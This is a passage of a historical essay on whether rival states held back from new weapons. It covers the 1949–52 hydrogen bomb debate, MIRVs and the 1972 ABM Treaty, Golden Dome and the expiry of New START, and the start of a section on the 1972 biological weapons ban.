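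All eight members hoped that the world could avoid the weapon, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six signed a majority statement by James Conant, the president of Harvard, calling for an unconditional commitment never to build it. They argued that such a bomb could only devastate huge areas and might become "a weapon of genocide". They feared that the fallout from a few large explosions could affect the whole world, and that owning the weapon would turn foreign opinion against the United States. They did not think an American Super would deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and if the Soviets attacked with one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. They also hoped to set an example that would limit how destructive war could become.

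Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted a conditional promise. They wrote that the president should declare it wrong to start developing such a bomb and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, and could then rely on its atomic bombs.

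The majority argued that atomic bombs would deter the Soviet Union whether or not it built the Super. Their hope that the Soviets would follow an American example of restraint was much weaker. Over lunch during the meeting, Oppenheimer told the physicist Luis Alvarez that the Soviets would build the Super if the United States did, but otherwise would not. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for this hope.

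Galison and Bernstein add that the committee never explained its change of mind. Its members had supported slow research on the Super since 1947. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. The proposal for a crash programme was a good reason to reconsider, but it doesn't account for why even the slow programme should stop.

### The case for building it

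Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, had asked on 5 October for an effort as large, if necessary, as the one that produced the first atomic bomb. Alvarez and Ernest Lawrence, another Berkeley physicist, told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead. McMahon soon passed the warning to the AEC.

The evidence for a Soviet lead was thin. Lawrence and Alvarez pointed out that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an expert on light elements, and that a country with few atomic bombs had every reason to concentrate on the next weapon. But Kapitza had left the Soviet bomb project at the end of 1945. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, admitted that the Americans knew almost nothing about Soviet work, and concluded that they should stop guessing at Soviet timetables and move as fast as their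 resources allowed. General Groves had likewise treated ignorance about the German bomb project as a reason to hurry.

But the advocates did not need to prove that the Soviets were ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, argued in November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They believed that American restraint would not stop the Soviets, and that an American bomb might deter them and would give commanders more options. In January they estimated that developing one bomb to find out whether it worked would cost $100 million to $200 million and would not seriously interfere with other programmes.

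They also rejected the moral argument. McMahon asked Truman why it was worse to burn 1,000 square miles with one bomb than to destroy the same area with 143 atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs wrote that war itself was immoral and that the blame belonged to whoever started it. Anyone who accepted the existing plans for atomic war had reason to take these objections seriously. DuBridge replied that a country whose moral position was already bad should try to improve it.

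Strauss put the security argument to Henry Smyth, a physicist and fellow commissioner, in three written questions. Smyth agreed that the Soviets could probably build a hydrogen bomb and that they might try. The third question was whether the United States could safely go without one, and Smyth wrote, "I don't know".

### Truman's decision

The AEC's commissioners voted three to two against the weapon on 9 November. Truman then asked three officials for advice. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, opposed the weapon, and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence, supported it. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, talked to Oppenheimer but was not persuaded. "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" he asked afterwards, as a colleague remembered it.

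By 19 January 1950 Truman had decided that the Joint Chiefs' case made sense. On 31 January the three advisers brought him a recommendation to go ahead, which Lilienthal had reluctantly accepted. The meeting lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who was probably repeating what Acheson had told him, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case they had no choice.

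Truman relied on the race argument in its simplest form. He asked only whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, and was correctly told that it could. He did not ask whether it would hold back if the United States did, or whether the United States could detect cheating. Fermi and Rabi had raised both points, but Bundy found no evidence that Acheson ever studied their proposal or that anyone presented it to Truman as a separate option.

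Domestic politics also pushed Truman towards approving the bomb. McMahon warned him that a member of the congressional committee was threatening to attack him publicly unless he approved it. Acheson was already under attack for "losing" China to the communists. Truman had forbidden officials and advisers to discuss the weapon in public, and wanted to decide before a public debate could force him into a decision. The ban therefore kept scientists who opposed the bomb from making their case publicly, while its supporters could still lobby the White House and Congress in private.

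The announcement was popular. In a poll taken around that time, 73 percent approved of building the bomb and 18 percent did not. But about half of the respondents would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, so Truman might have had some public support for making an offer before he committed himself.

Even so, fear of the Soviet Union was probably the main cause of the decision. Work on the Super had barely moved for years but became urgent within weeks of the Soviet test, and its advocates gave the same reason in secret as in public. Domestic pressure explains why Truman decided so quickly and considered so few alternatives.

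### The proposal to postpone the first test

Truman had ordered a weapon that nobody knew how to make. In 1950, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the fusion reaction would die out. In November the AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, told Congress that one hydrogen bomb might require as much scarce material as 100 or 150 atomic bombs.

In March 1951 Ulam and Teller found a way around the problem. Earlier designs used an atomic bomb to heat the fusion fuel. The new one used the bomb's X-rays to compress the fuel to a very high density, so that it would burn much more readily. Oppenheimer later called the idea "technically sweet" and said that when scientists see something like that, they go ahead with it and argue about its use afterwards. Hans Bethe, an early opponent, joined the project for a different reason. He had said he would help if the Soviets might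 get the bomb first. The Korean War had also weakened open opposition among scientists.

A last attempt to stop the weapon came in 1952 from a panel that Acheson had appointed in April to advise him on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, Bundy was its secretary, and its members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. The panel wanted to postpone the first full test, due in November, and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban such tests. Members worried that even a written proposal could cause trouble, and a note from Acheson's office, held by the Truman Library (1952), records their fear that journalists would get hold of their report.

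The panel argued that a successful American test would prove the bomb was possible and make the Soviet Union try harder to match it. Hydrogen bombs might also help the Soviet Union more than the United States, because America and its allies had more large cities to lose and the Soviets could get more destructive power from their limited supply of bomb material. The panel thought the United States could safely wait because it was well ahead in atomic bombs.

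A test ban would have avoided the inspection problem that had helped defeat international control in 1946. A country could do calculations and build parts in secret, but the General Advisory Committee had explained in 1949 that only a full explosion would show whether a design worked. An explosion of several megatons, each equal to a million tons of TNT, would scatter radioactive debris far beyond the country's borders. Planes in international airspace could collect such debris, as one had done in September 1949. Neither country would have to admit inspectors, so neither would reveal the locations of its bases or factories. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, both could have had enough transparency without giving up much security.

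The ban would still have left some difficult questions. Bundy later suggested forbidding any explosion with a fusion reaction large enough for its debris to reach the international atmosphere. Taken literally, that could have ruled out tests of the booster, which the General Advisory Committee supported and the United States first tested in 1951. Either side could also have prepared a bomb in secret and tested it when it chose. But the other side would have had some time to respond, since American officials expected to need about 18 months after their own successful test before they could add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile.

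Paul Nitze, who headed policy planning at the State Department, opposed the ban. He expected the Soviets to use it to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that detection from a distance would always work, and hoped that an American lead would frighten the Soviets into accepting disarmament. In October Acheson and the new secretary of defence, Robert Lovett, rejected the panel's proposal, and it never reached Truman. Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it.

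The United States carried out the test, known as Mike, on 1 November 1952. The two countries' main tests over the next three years were as follows.

| Date | Country and test | Yield | Type of device |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States, Mike | 10.4 megatons | A small atomic explosion ignites a large fusion explosion; the device was the size of a house |
| November 1952 | United States, King | 0.5 megatons | An atomic bomb without fusion |
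| August 1953 | Soviet Union, "Joe 4" | About 0.4 megatons | A large atomic charge burns a fairly small amount of fusion fuel |
| March 1954 | United States, Bravo | 15 megatons | The same principle as Mike, in a form that a plane could carry |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | About 1.6 megatons | The first Soviet bomb on the same principle as Mike |

The Soviet Union announced its 1953 test, Joe 4, as a hydrogen bomb, which made it seem only nine months behind the United States. But the American Mike test was about 26 times as powerful, and the Soviets did not test a bomb of the same kind until three years after it. The Soviets were ahead in one respect in 1953, because Joe 4 used a solid fuel and could have become a practical weapon fairly easily, whereas Mike needed liquid deuterium and was far too big to drop from a plane.

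### What restraint would have cost the United States

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. The United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs, and would have started a crash programme for the Super as soon as it detected Joe 4 in August 1953.

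In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets test their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they actually did. York estimated that the United States would have tested its own between September 1955 and April 1956, at most five months later. Until then, the United States would have had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, and its King bomb was at least as powerful as Joe 4. York also expected that building a large arsenal would take several years after a successful test. A few months' delay would therefore have mattered less than the capacity to produce bombs, in which the United States was ahead.

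York thought a longer Soviet delay was more likely, with a test in 1957 or 1958. Mike had proved to the Soviets that a much better design existed, and its fallout might have contained clues to that design. The fallout argument now looks weaker, because Soviet equipment was probably not good enough to do the analysis. News of the explosion could still have encouraged Soviet scientists, but nobody knows how much time it saved them.

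The worst case assumes that American scientists would have found the crucial design about as quickly after 1953 as they did after 1950, though it doesn't depend on a Soviet delay. York had reasons to expect this, including better computers and wider support for the programme. But the design could have taken longer to find. Teller and Ulam had their idea during calculations for a 1951 fusion experiment that the United States planned in response to the Soviet atomic bomb, and the committee's advice might have prevented that experiment. If the idea had taken two years longer, the Soviet lead could have grown from five months to almost two and a half years.

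Even then, the Soviet Union would have faced retaliation from a much larger atomic arsenal. York's main conclusion that restraint would probably not have left the United States defenceless therefore seems sound. Strauss claimed that without Truman's decision the Soviets might not have given the country time to catch up, which Bundy called "almost surely nonsense". But Bundy also thought that any president would have suffered severe political damage if the United States had refused to build the bomb and the Soviets had then seemed to make a breakthrough.

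### Whether an agreement was possible

York asked whether the United States could safely hold back alone. The evidence suggests that Stalin would not have held back in return. A group of Soviet physicists including Andrei Sakharov had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, before the American debate began. York dates the start of high-priority programmes in both countries to late 1949 or early 1950, and Bundy found no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated. David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes the hydrogen bomb as the natural next step after the atomic bomb for Soviet leaders and scientists.

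Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his circle from developing the hydrogen bomb. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have tried to exploit it. Sakharov worked on the programme, but he was a young physicist and not one of Stalin's political advisers. He was also judging how Stalin would have reacted if the United States had stopped or suspended its own work. No one ever offered Stalin a ban that either side could verify from afar and abandon if the other cheated.

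Stalin would have had good reasons to refuse a ban on hydrogen bombs as well. It would have preserved the American lead in atomic bombs, and if hydrogen bombs favoured the Soviet Union, as the 1952 panel argued, he had less reason to give them up.

Still, the United States would have lost little by making an offer in early 1950. The Mike test was almost three years away, and theoretical work could have continued during the talks. If Stalin had refused, Truman could have gone ahead with a stronger case at home and abroad. Bundy, who had a personal interest in the question as the panel's former secretary, complained that neither government even raised the possibility with the other, though he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted. The record supports his complaint, but it cannot show that the two countries missed an agreement they could have reached.

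The 1952 proposal may have had a better chance than the one in 1949, because both countries were about to change leaders. York thought that Eisenhower and Khrushchev were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been, though he put their chance of stopping the hydrogen bomb at much less than even. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after Mike. In the spring of 1954, after fallout from Bravo made Japanese fishermen ill and the test set off international protests, Eisenhower seriously considered a halt to testing. He worried that the world would go on thinking "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, opposed a halt, as did the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defence, and in June Eisenhower reluctantly gave way. Both countries had already tested fusion weapons, so a ban could no longer have prevented their invention.

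## Nuclear missiles and missile defence, 1957–2026

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a hydrogen bomb between the Soviet Union and the United States in about half an hour, and at first nothing could stop it. During the 1960s both countries worked on missiles with several separately aimed warheads and on interceptors that could shoot warheads down. In 1972 they signed a treaty that strictly limited interceptors, but they set no limit on the warheads. The same leaders negotiated over both technologies at the same time, so the different results help show when rivals will hold back.

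### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), alarm at these successes among intelligence analysts, politicians and the public caused the "missile gap" crisis, the fear that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. In 1958 the United States created NASA and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and began funding science and language teaching through the National Defense Education Act.

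American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about how many missiles the Soviets would have. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a secret memorandum, lists their forecasts from 1960. A *National Intelligence Estimate* of September 1961, which the State Department later published, drastically reduced them.

| Source | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
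|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | 75–125 launchers |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 launchers | About 250 launchers |

Even the new estimate was too high. According to a later assessment in the State Department's records, the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers, the number usually given in accounts of the missile gap. The Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs, had made the highest forecast, as one would expect if it benefited from exaggerating the threat. But the Army and Navy competed with it for money, so they had a reason to prefer low numbers.

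According to the September estimate, the Soviets had chosen to build few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. Analysts expected the Soviet force to grow quickly once that model was ready, perhaps by 100 to 150 launchers a year from 1963. American leaders therefore still had some reason to build, even though they had been wrong about Soviet strength in 1961. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. Most of them entered service after Washington learned that the gap was in its favour. In late 1966 the Pentagon expected the Soviets to have at most about 550 ICBM launchers by the middle of 1968. The Soviets built faster than that, and had around 1,000 when arms talks began in 1969.

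### How each weapon justified the other

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) releases several warheads in space, each aimed at a different target. This lets a country multiply its warheads without building more missiles. Missile defence, which officials called anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defence, used large radars to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors to them.

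Missile defences and MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each aimed separately) each gave the other side a reason to build the other. If a country can stop 100 warheads, its rival can overwhelm the defence by putting three on each of 100 missiles. MIRVs also make it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one missile in its silo. With single-warhead missiles, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles to disarm its rival, twice as many as it has. With three warheads per missile, it would need only 667 and would have 333 left. The threatened country then has a reason to defend its silos with interceptors.

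*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) traces this pattern through American records. President Lyndon Johnson approved the MIRV programme in January 1965, partly as a precaution against Soviet missile defence and partly as a cheap way to increase firepower. The Soviets began to build a defence around Moscow, and in 1967 Johnson reluctantly approved a light American system called Sentinel. In 1969 Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which was to protect American missile silos. He publicly justified Safeguard by pointing to the SS-9, a large new Soviet missile.

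In private, officials gave other reasons for wanting MIRVs. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from June 1969 record that Nixon asked whether MIRVs were important because they could hit additional targets. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered, "Targets." A year later David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, wrote that it would be easier to defend MIRVs before Congress if the Soviets kept a missile defence around Moscow. Soviet missile defence was a real military concern, but by then it was also a convenient argument for a weapon the Pentagon wanted anyway.

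### The arms talks of 1969–1972

Johnson had proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, but the Soviet Union was far behind and refused. From December 1966 he sought a freeze that would also cover missile defence. Soviet leaders wanted to catch up first, and agreed to serious talks only in the summer of 1968. The United States made its first MIRV test flight on 16 August. Days later, the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia stopped the talks before they began.

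Gerard Smith, whom Nixon chose as chief negotiator, wanted to ban MIRVs before either country had finished testing them. In 1969 he proposed that both sides "stop where we are", with no more ICBM launchers, no MIRVs and no further missile defence. His agency warned that the Soviets could eventually put eight warheads on each of 400 SS-9s, which would give them 3,200 accurate warheads to aim at American silos. Safeguard's few hundred interceptors could not stop that many.

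Nixon called the proposal a gimmick at the June meeting, but he also asked why the United States should not stop testing for a year. Wheeler objected that the American design was not yet satisfactory, whereas the Soviet one might be. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, suggested that the Soviets might have moved ahead. The Soviets had tested a missile that released three warheads, but according to Kieninger they did not start testing MIRVs until the summer of 1973, almost five years after the United States. American leaders thus rejected a pause partly because they feared that the Soviets might have caught up or moved ahead.

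Preliminary talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Nixon did not let his delegation raise MIRVs, and the Soviets did not raise them either. Officials in Washington were still divided. *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, March 1970), a State Department memorandum, argued that a MIRV ban combined with very little missile defence would serve American security best. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep MIRVs and build a nationwide defence.

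When the full talks began in Vienna in April 1970, each government offered a different ban on MIRVs.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Banned | Allowed |
| **Production** | Allowed | Banned |
| **Deployment** | Banned | Banned |
| **Inspection on site** | Required | None |

A ban on flight tests was the only limit on MIRVs that either side could check without inspectors. Satellites and radar could detect test flights but not what a factory was making, and Time magazine reported in 1969 that a spy satellite could not show how many warheads a missile carried. No military would rely on a MIRV it had not tested, so a ban could work, but only if it began before testing was complete.

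Each side's offer would have hurt mainly the other. The American offer would have stopped the Soviets from developing MIRVs while letting the United States build and stockpile a design it had already tested. The Soviet offer would have let the Soviets finish their tests while forbidding the Americans to produce any MIRVs, and neither side could have checked that the other was complying.

Kieninger believes the White House designed its offer to fail. Congress wanted a ban, so Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger proposed one but added inspections they knew the Soviets would refuse. The State Department, Smith's agency, Kissinger's scientific advisers and an outside committee under the banker John McCloy all thought the United States could safely monitor a ban without inspections. An American delegate told WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that the delegation had asked to add a ban on production,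 which would have removed the most obvious unfairness, and that Washington had refused.

The delegate also said that senior Soviet officials later told him their government would have accepted a test ban, even though it would have left the Soviet Union behind. This evidence is second-hand and open to doubt. The Soviets had refused a freeze in 1964 because they were behind, and they never proposed a test ban themselves. Kissinger did not think they were ready for a ban, but he did not let the delegation find out whether they were. The Americans finished testing in the summer of 1970, so a ban after that would have bound only the Soviets.

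Talks on missile defence went much better. In April 1970 the Americans proposed that each side should defend only its capital, and the Soviets quickly agreed, since they already had a system around Moscow. In June and again in December, the Soviets offered to sign an agreement on missile defence alone. Garrity and Mahan explain in *Nixon and Arms Control* that such a deal would have let the Soviets continue their missile build-up. Nixon and Kissinger refused to give up Safeguard unless the Soviets also accepted limits on missiles.

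Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, negotiated a compromise without the knowledge of the American delegation or the secretary of state. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would limit missile defence and, at the same time, freeze some offensive weapons. In July the chief Soviet negotiator asked whether a complete ban on missile defence was possible. Smith wanted to propose one, but Nixon refused to renegotiate the compromise.

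The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A separate five-year agreement froze ICBMs at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. According to the Defense Department's official history, the five-year agreement did not limit MIRVs or the number of warheads.

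### Why they limited only missile defence

A limit on missile defence was easy to check because the defences needed huge radars that satellites could photograph. Until the summer of 1970 a ban on MIRV tests was also easy to check, so ease of verification does not explain why the two had different outcomes. Inspection became a serious obstacle to the ban only because the Americans kept testing while they negotiated.

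The balance of advantage better explains why the two countries limited missile defences but not MIRVs. Neither had a lead in missile defence that it was determined to keep. Safeguard, the American system, had survived in the Senate by a single vote, and Soviet leaders wanted to avoid an expensive race. If both countries built defences, each would also need more warheads to overcome the other's. The United States led in MIRVs and expected to benefit from them. In 1971 Nixon privately told his military chiefs, "we are not gonna freeze ourselves." In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where America had "a significant advantage".

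Nixon's priorities also affected the result. He told Kissinger that he could not care less about the talks, and for a time he made progress conditional on Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze, says that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal to improve relations with Moscow and did not care about its details. Another president might have listened to Smith. Johnson was more interested in arms control, and Raymond Garthoff, one of his officials, believed that Johnson would have proposed a ban on both technologies if the 1968 talks had taken place.

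The ABM Treaty is also weaker evidence that rivals can hold back than it first appears, because each country gave up a defence that the other could easily have overwhelmed. The treaty was still an important achievement. It kept both countries from spending heavily on defences that would have encouraged even larger arsenals, and it remained in force while the technology improved.

### What the American lead was worth

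In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to defend the agreements. He said that America's 1,710 missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side. Haig probably included other weapons in the Soviet figure, because it exceeds the number of missiles the agreement allowed the Soviets, and none of those missiles yet had MIRVs. Without MIRVs, the American missiles would have carried only one warhead each, or 1,710 in total.

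The Soviets tested MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them the following year. Their missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads, and they were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their ICBMs. In March 1973 Kissinger had already warned that if the Soviets built equally good MIRVs, "it just makes it a first strike world again." That April, the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Nixon* listed the option of forbidding the Soviets to put MIRVs on ICBMs while the United States kept its own. When Kissinger proposed this in Zavidovo in May, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, rejected it outright. Kissinger later admitted to a colleague that the American position was so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it.

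In November 1974 the two sides agreed in principle to limit each side to 1,320 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, which left room for thousands more warheads. In September 1990, shortly before they signed their first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear forces, the United States declared 10,563 warheads and the Soviet Union 10,271, including weapons on bombers.

The United States had been a few years ahead, which had made it unwilling to stop. By the time it wanted limits, it could no longer offer the Soviets a deal in which both sides stopped before deployment. The hydrogen bomb had followed a similar course. Until the United States carried out its test, it could have offered a test ban that both countries could check from a distance. The Soviets might have refused in both cases, but only a serious American offer could have shown whether they would.

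### The end of the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. It remained in force during Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 plan for a far more ambitious missile shield, based partly in space, which the United States never deployed. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, and it did so in June 2002. He argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, and that Russia was no longer an enemy.

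When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia was weak and relations were good, so Washington thought it could leave with few consequences. Competition with Russia therefore did not directly cause the withdrawal. During the Cold War, great-power rivalry had helped to sustain restraint in missile defence, because each side feared how the other would respond if it built a large system.

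Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. The Russian parliament had approved START II in 2000 on condition that the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty. A ban on the most dangerous kind of MIRV, which Smith had sought in 1969, thus failed partly because the limits on missile defence had ended.

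In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons and said that Russia had developed them in response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Two of them, Avangard and Kinzhal, are hypersonic missiles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. Ordinary ICBM warheads also travel that fast, but a hypersonic glider such as Avangard flies within the atmosphere for much of its journey and can change course. Ground radar detects it later than an ICBM warhead, and interceptors designed to hit warheads in space cannot reach it while it glides.

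### Whether Russia and China would have built them anyway

The strongest evidence for Putin's explanation comes from weapons that would be hard to justify if missile defence did not exist. A nuclear-powered torpedo, for example, takes longer to reach its target than an ordinary ballistic missile. But Russia had other reasons to build several of the systems.

| Russian system | What it is | Reasons to build it apart from American missile defence |
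|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | A large ICBM with many warheads | Russia needed to replace an ageing Soviet missile |
| Avangard | A hypersonic glider that an ICBM carries | Few military ones; the idea goes back to a Soviet response to Reagan's plan |
| Kinzhal | A ballistic missile that aircraft launch | It can strike regional targets, as Russia has done in Ukraine |
| Burevestnik | A nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range | Few, since ordinary missiles can already reach the United States |
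| Poseidon | A nuclear-powered torpedo for attacking coasts | Few, except as another way to retaliate |

Soviet engineers began work on a glider like Avangard in the 1980s, while the ABM Treaty was in force, so the American withdrawal from the treaty cannot have started the work. But they were responding to an American plan for missile defence, and Russia might have had less reason to finish the glider if the treaty had survived.

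Putin also had political reasons to announce the weapons when he did, less than three weeks before a presidential election. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, argues that Russia and China selectively reveal advanced weapons to make their rivals reassess the military balance. A government with that aim might exaggerate both the weapons and the provocation. No internal Russian records confirm Putin's public explanation, whereas the American records from 1969 show officials speaking frankly in private.

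The size of the American defence also counts against the Russian explanation. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that can protect it against ICBMs. Even if every one worked, they could not stop well over 1,000 Russian warheads. Russia's concern makes more sense if its leaders feared what the United States might build next, once no treaty limited the number or location of its interceptors.

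China had more reason to worry, although it never joined the treaty. In the early 2000s it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the mainland United States, so a few dozen interceptors could have threatened its ability to retaliate, especially after an American first strike had destroyed some of its missiles. It has since built hundreds of new silos, and in 2021 it tested a hypersonic glider that travelled around much of the globe. But the largest expansion came almost two decades after the American withdrawal, when China was much richer and its relations with Washington had deteriorated, so other motives could explain the timing. China also has hypersonic missiles for attacking bases and ships in Asia, which it would want for a war over Taiwan whether or not the United States could defend its cities.

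The objection is therefore right about Sarmat, Kinzhal and China's regional missiles, which would probably exist in some form even if the treaty had survived. It is much weaker for Poseidon and Burevestnik. American missile defence probably also made China's long-range expansion larger, though nobody can say by how much.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger missile defence, now called Golden Dome. Earlier American systems were designed to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. Golden Dome is also meant to stop missiles from Russia and China, which makes those two countries' old fears about American defence much more plausible.

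The most ambitious part of Golden Dome would use interceptors in orbit to destroy missiles soon after launch, before they could release warheads or decoys. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) reports that companies are competing to build this network, which does not yet exist. It could need thousands of interceptors because satellites in low orbit keep moving around the Earth and a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so at any moment nearly all of the interceptors would be too far away to help.

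Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites an American Physical Society study which found that stopping a single modern solid-fuel ICBM could take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit. Wilkins multiplies this by the 750 or so ICBMs that Russia and China may have, and gets 1.2 million interceptors. That total is too high for missiles launched from widely separated places, because interceptors out of range of one launch site may be within range of another. But if many missiles are launched together from the same area, the number of interceptors needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of missiles.

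The Pentagon expects to spend $185 billion on Golden Dome, while the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, estimates $1.2 trillion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). The physicists Lamb and Grego reject the whole project in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026). Such objections would be somewhat weaker if AI made interceptors much cheaper, as some people who fear for nuclear deterrence expect.

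Even a defence that would fail could restart the cycle of the 1960s. Russian and Chinese planners must decide what to build years before they can know how well Golden Dome will work, and it is safer for them to assume it will work well. The cheapest response would be to put more warheads on missiles they already have.

### Nuclear forces after New START

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It took effect in 2011 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Each country's inspectors could visit the other's bases and count the warheads on selected missiles, the kind of check that Moscow had refused in 1970. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits.

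New START expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement, and Trump turned him down. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called instead for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

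Without the treaty, either country can quickly add warheads, because many of their missiles carry fewer than they could hold and both countries keep spares in storage. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, told the state news agency Sputnik that the United States had let the treaty lapse because it wanted to use this capacity (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). Russia had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but the problem he described has existed since MIRVs appeared half a century ago, because satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

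On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

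The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 Russia had about 4,300 nuclear warheads available for military use, the United States 3,700 and China at least 600. All three countries are modernising their forces, and China's arsenal has been growing fastest.

The Arms Control Association wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing long-range missiles and bombers. A freeze at 2025 levels would leave China with less than a sixth of the American total. China could object that this would preserve the American lead, which is why the Soviet Union rejected President Johnson's proposed freeze in 1964. Equal limits at the American level would avoid that problem but would allow China to build some 3,000 more warheads.

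## Biological weapons after the 1972 ban

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Two years later Soviet leaders secretly approved a huge expansion of their own programme. Both governments then signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but gave nobody the power to inspect.

### Why the United States gave them up

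The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, but Nixon's advisers saw little military use for them. The weapons' effects were slow and hard to predict, and the country could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that America would never use germs and would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

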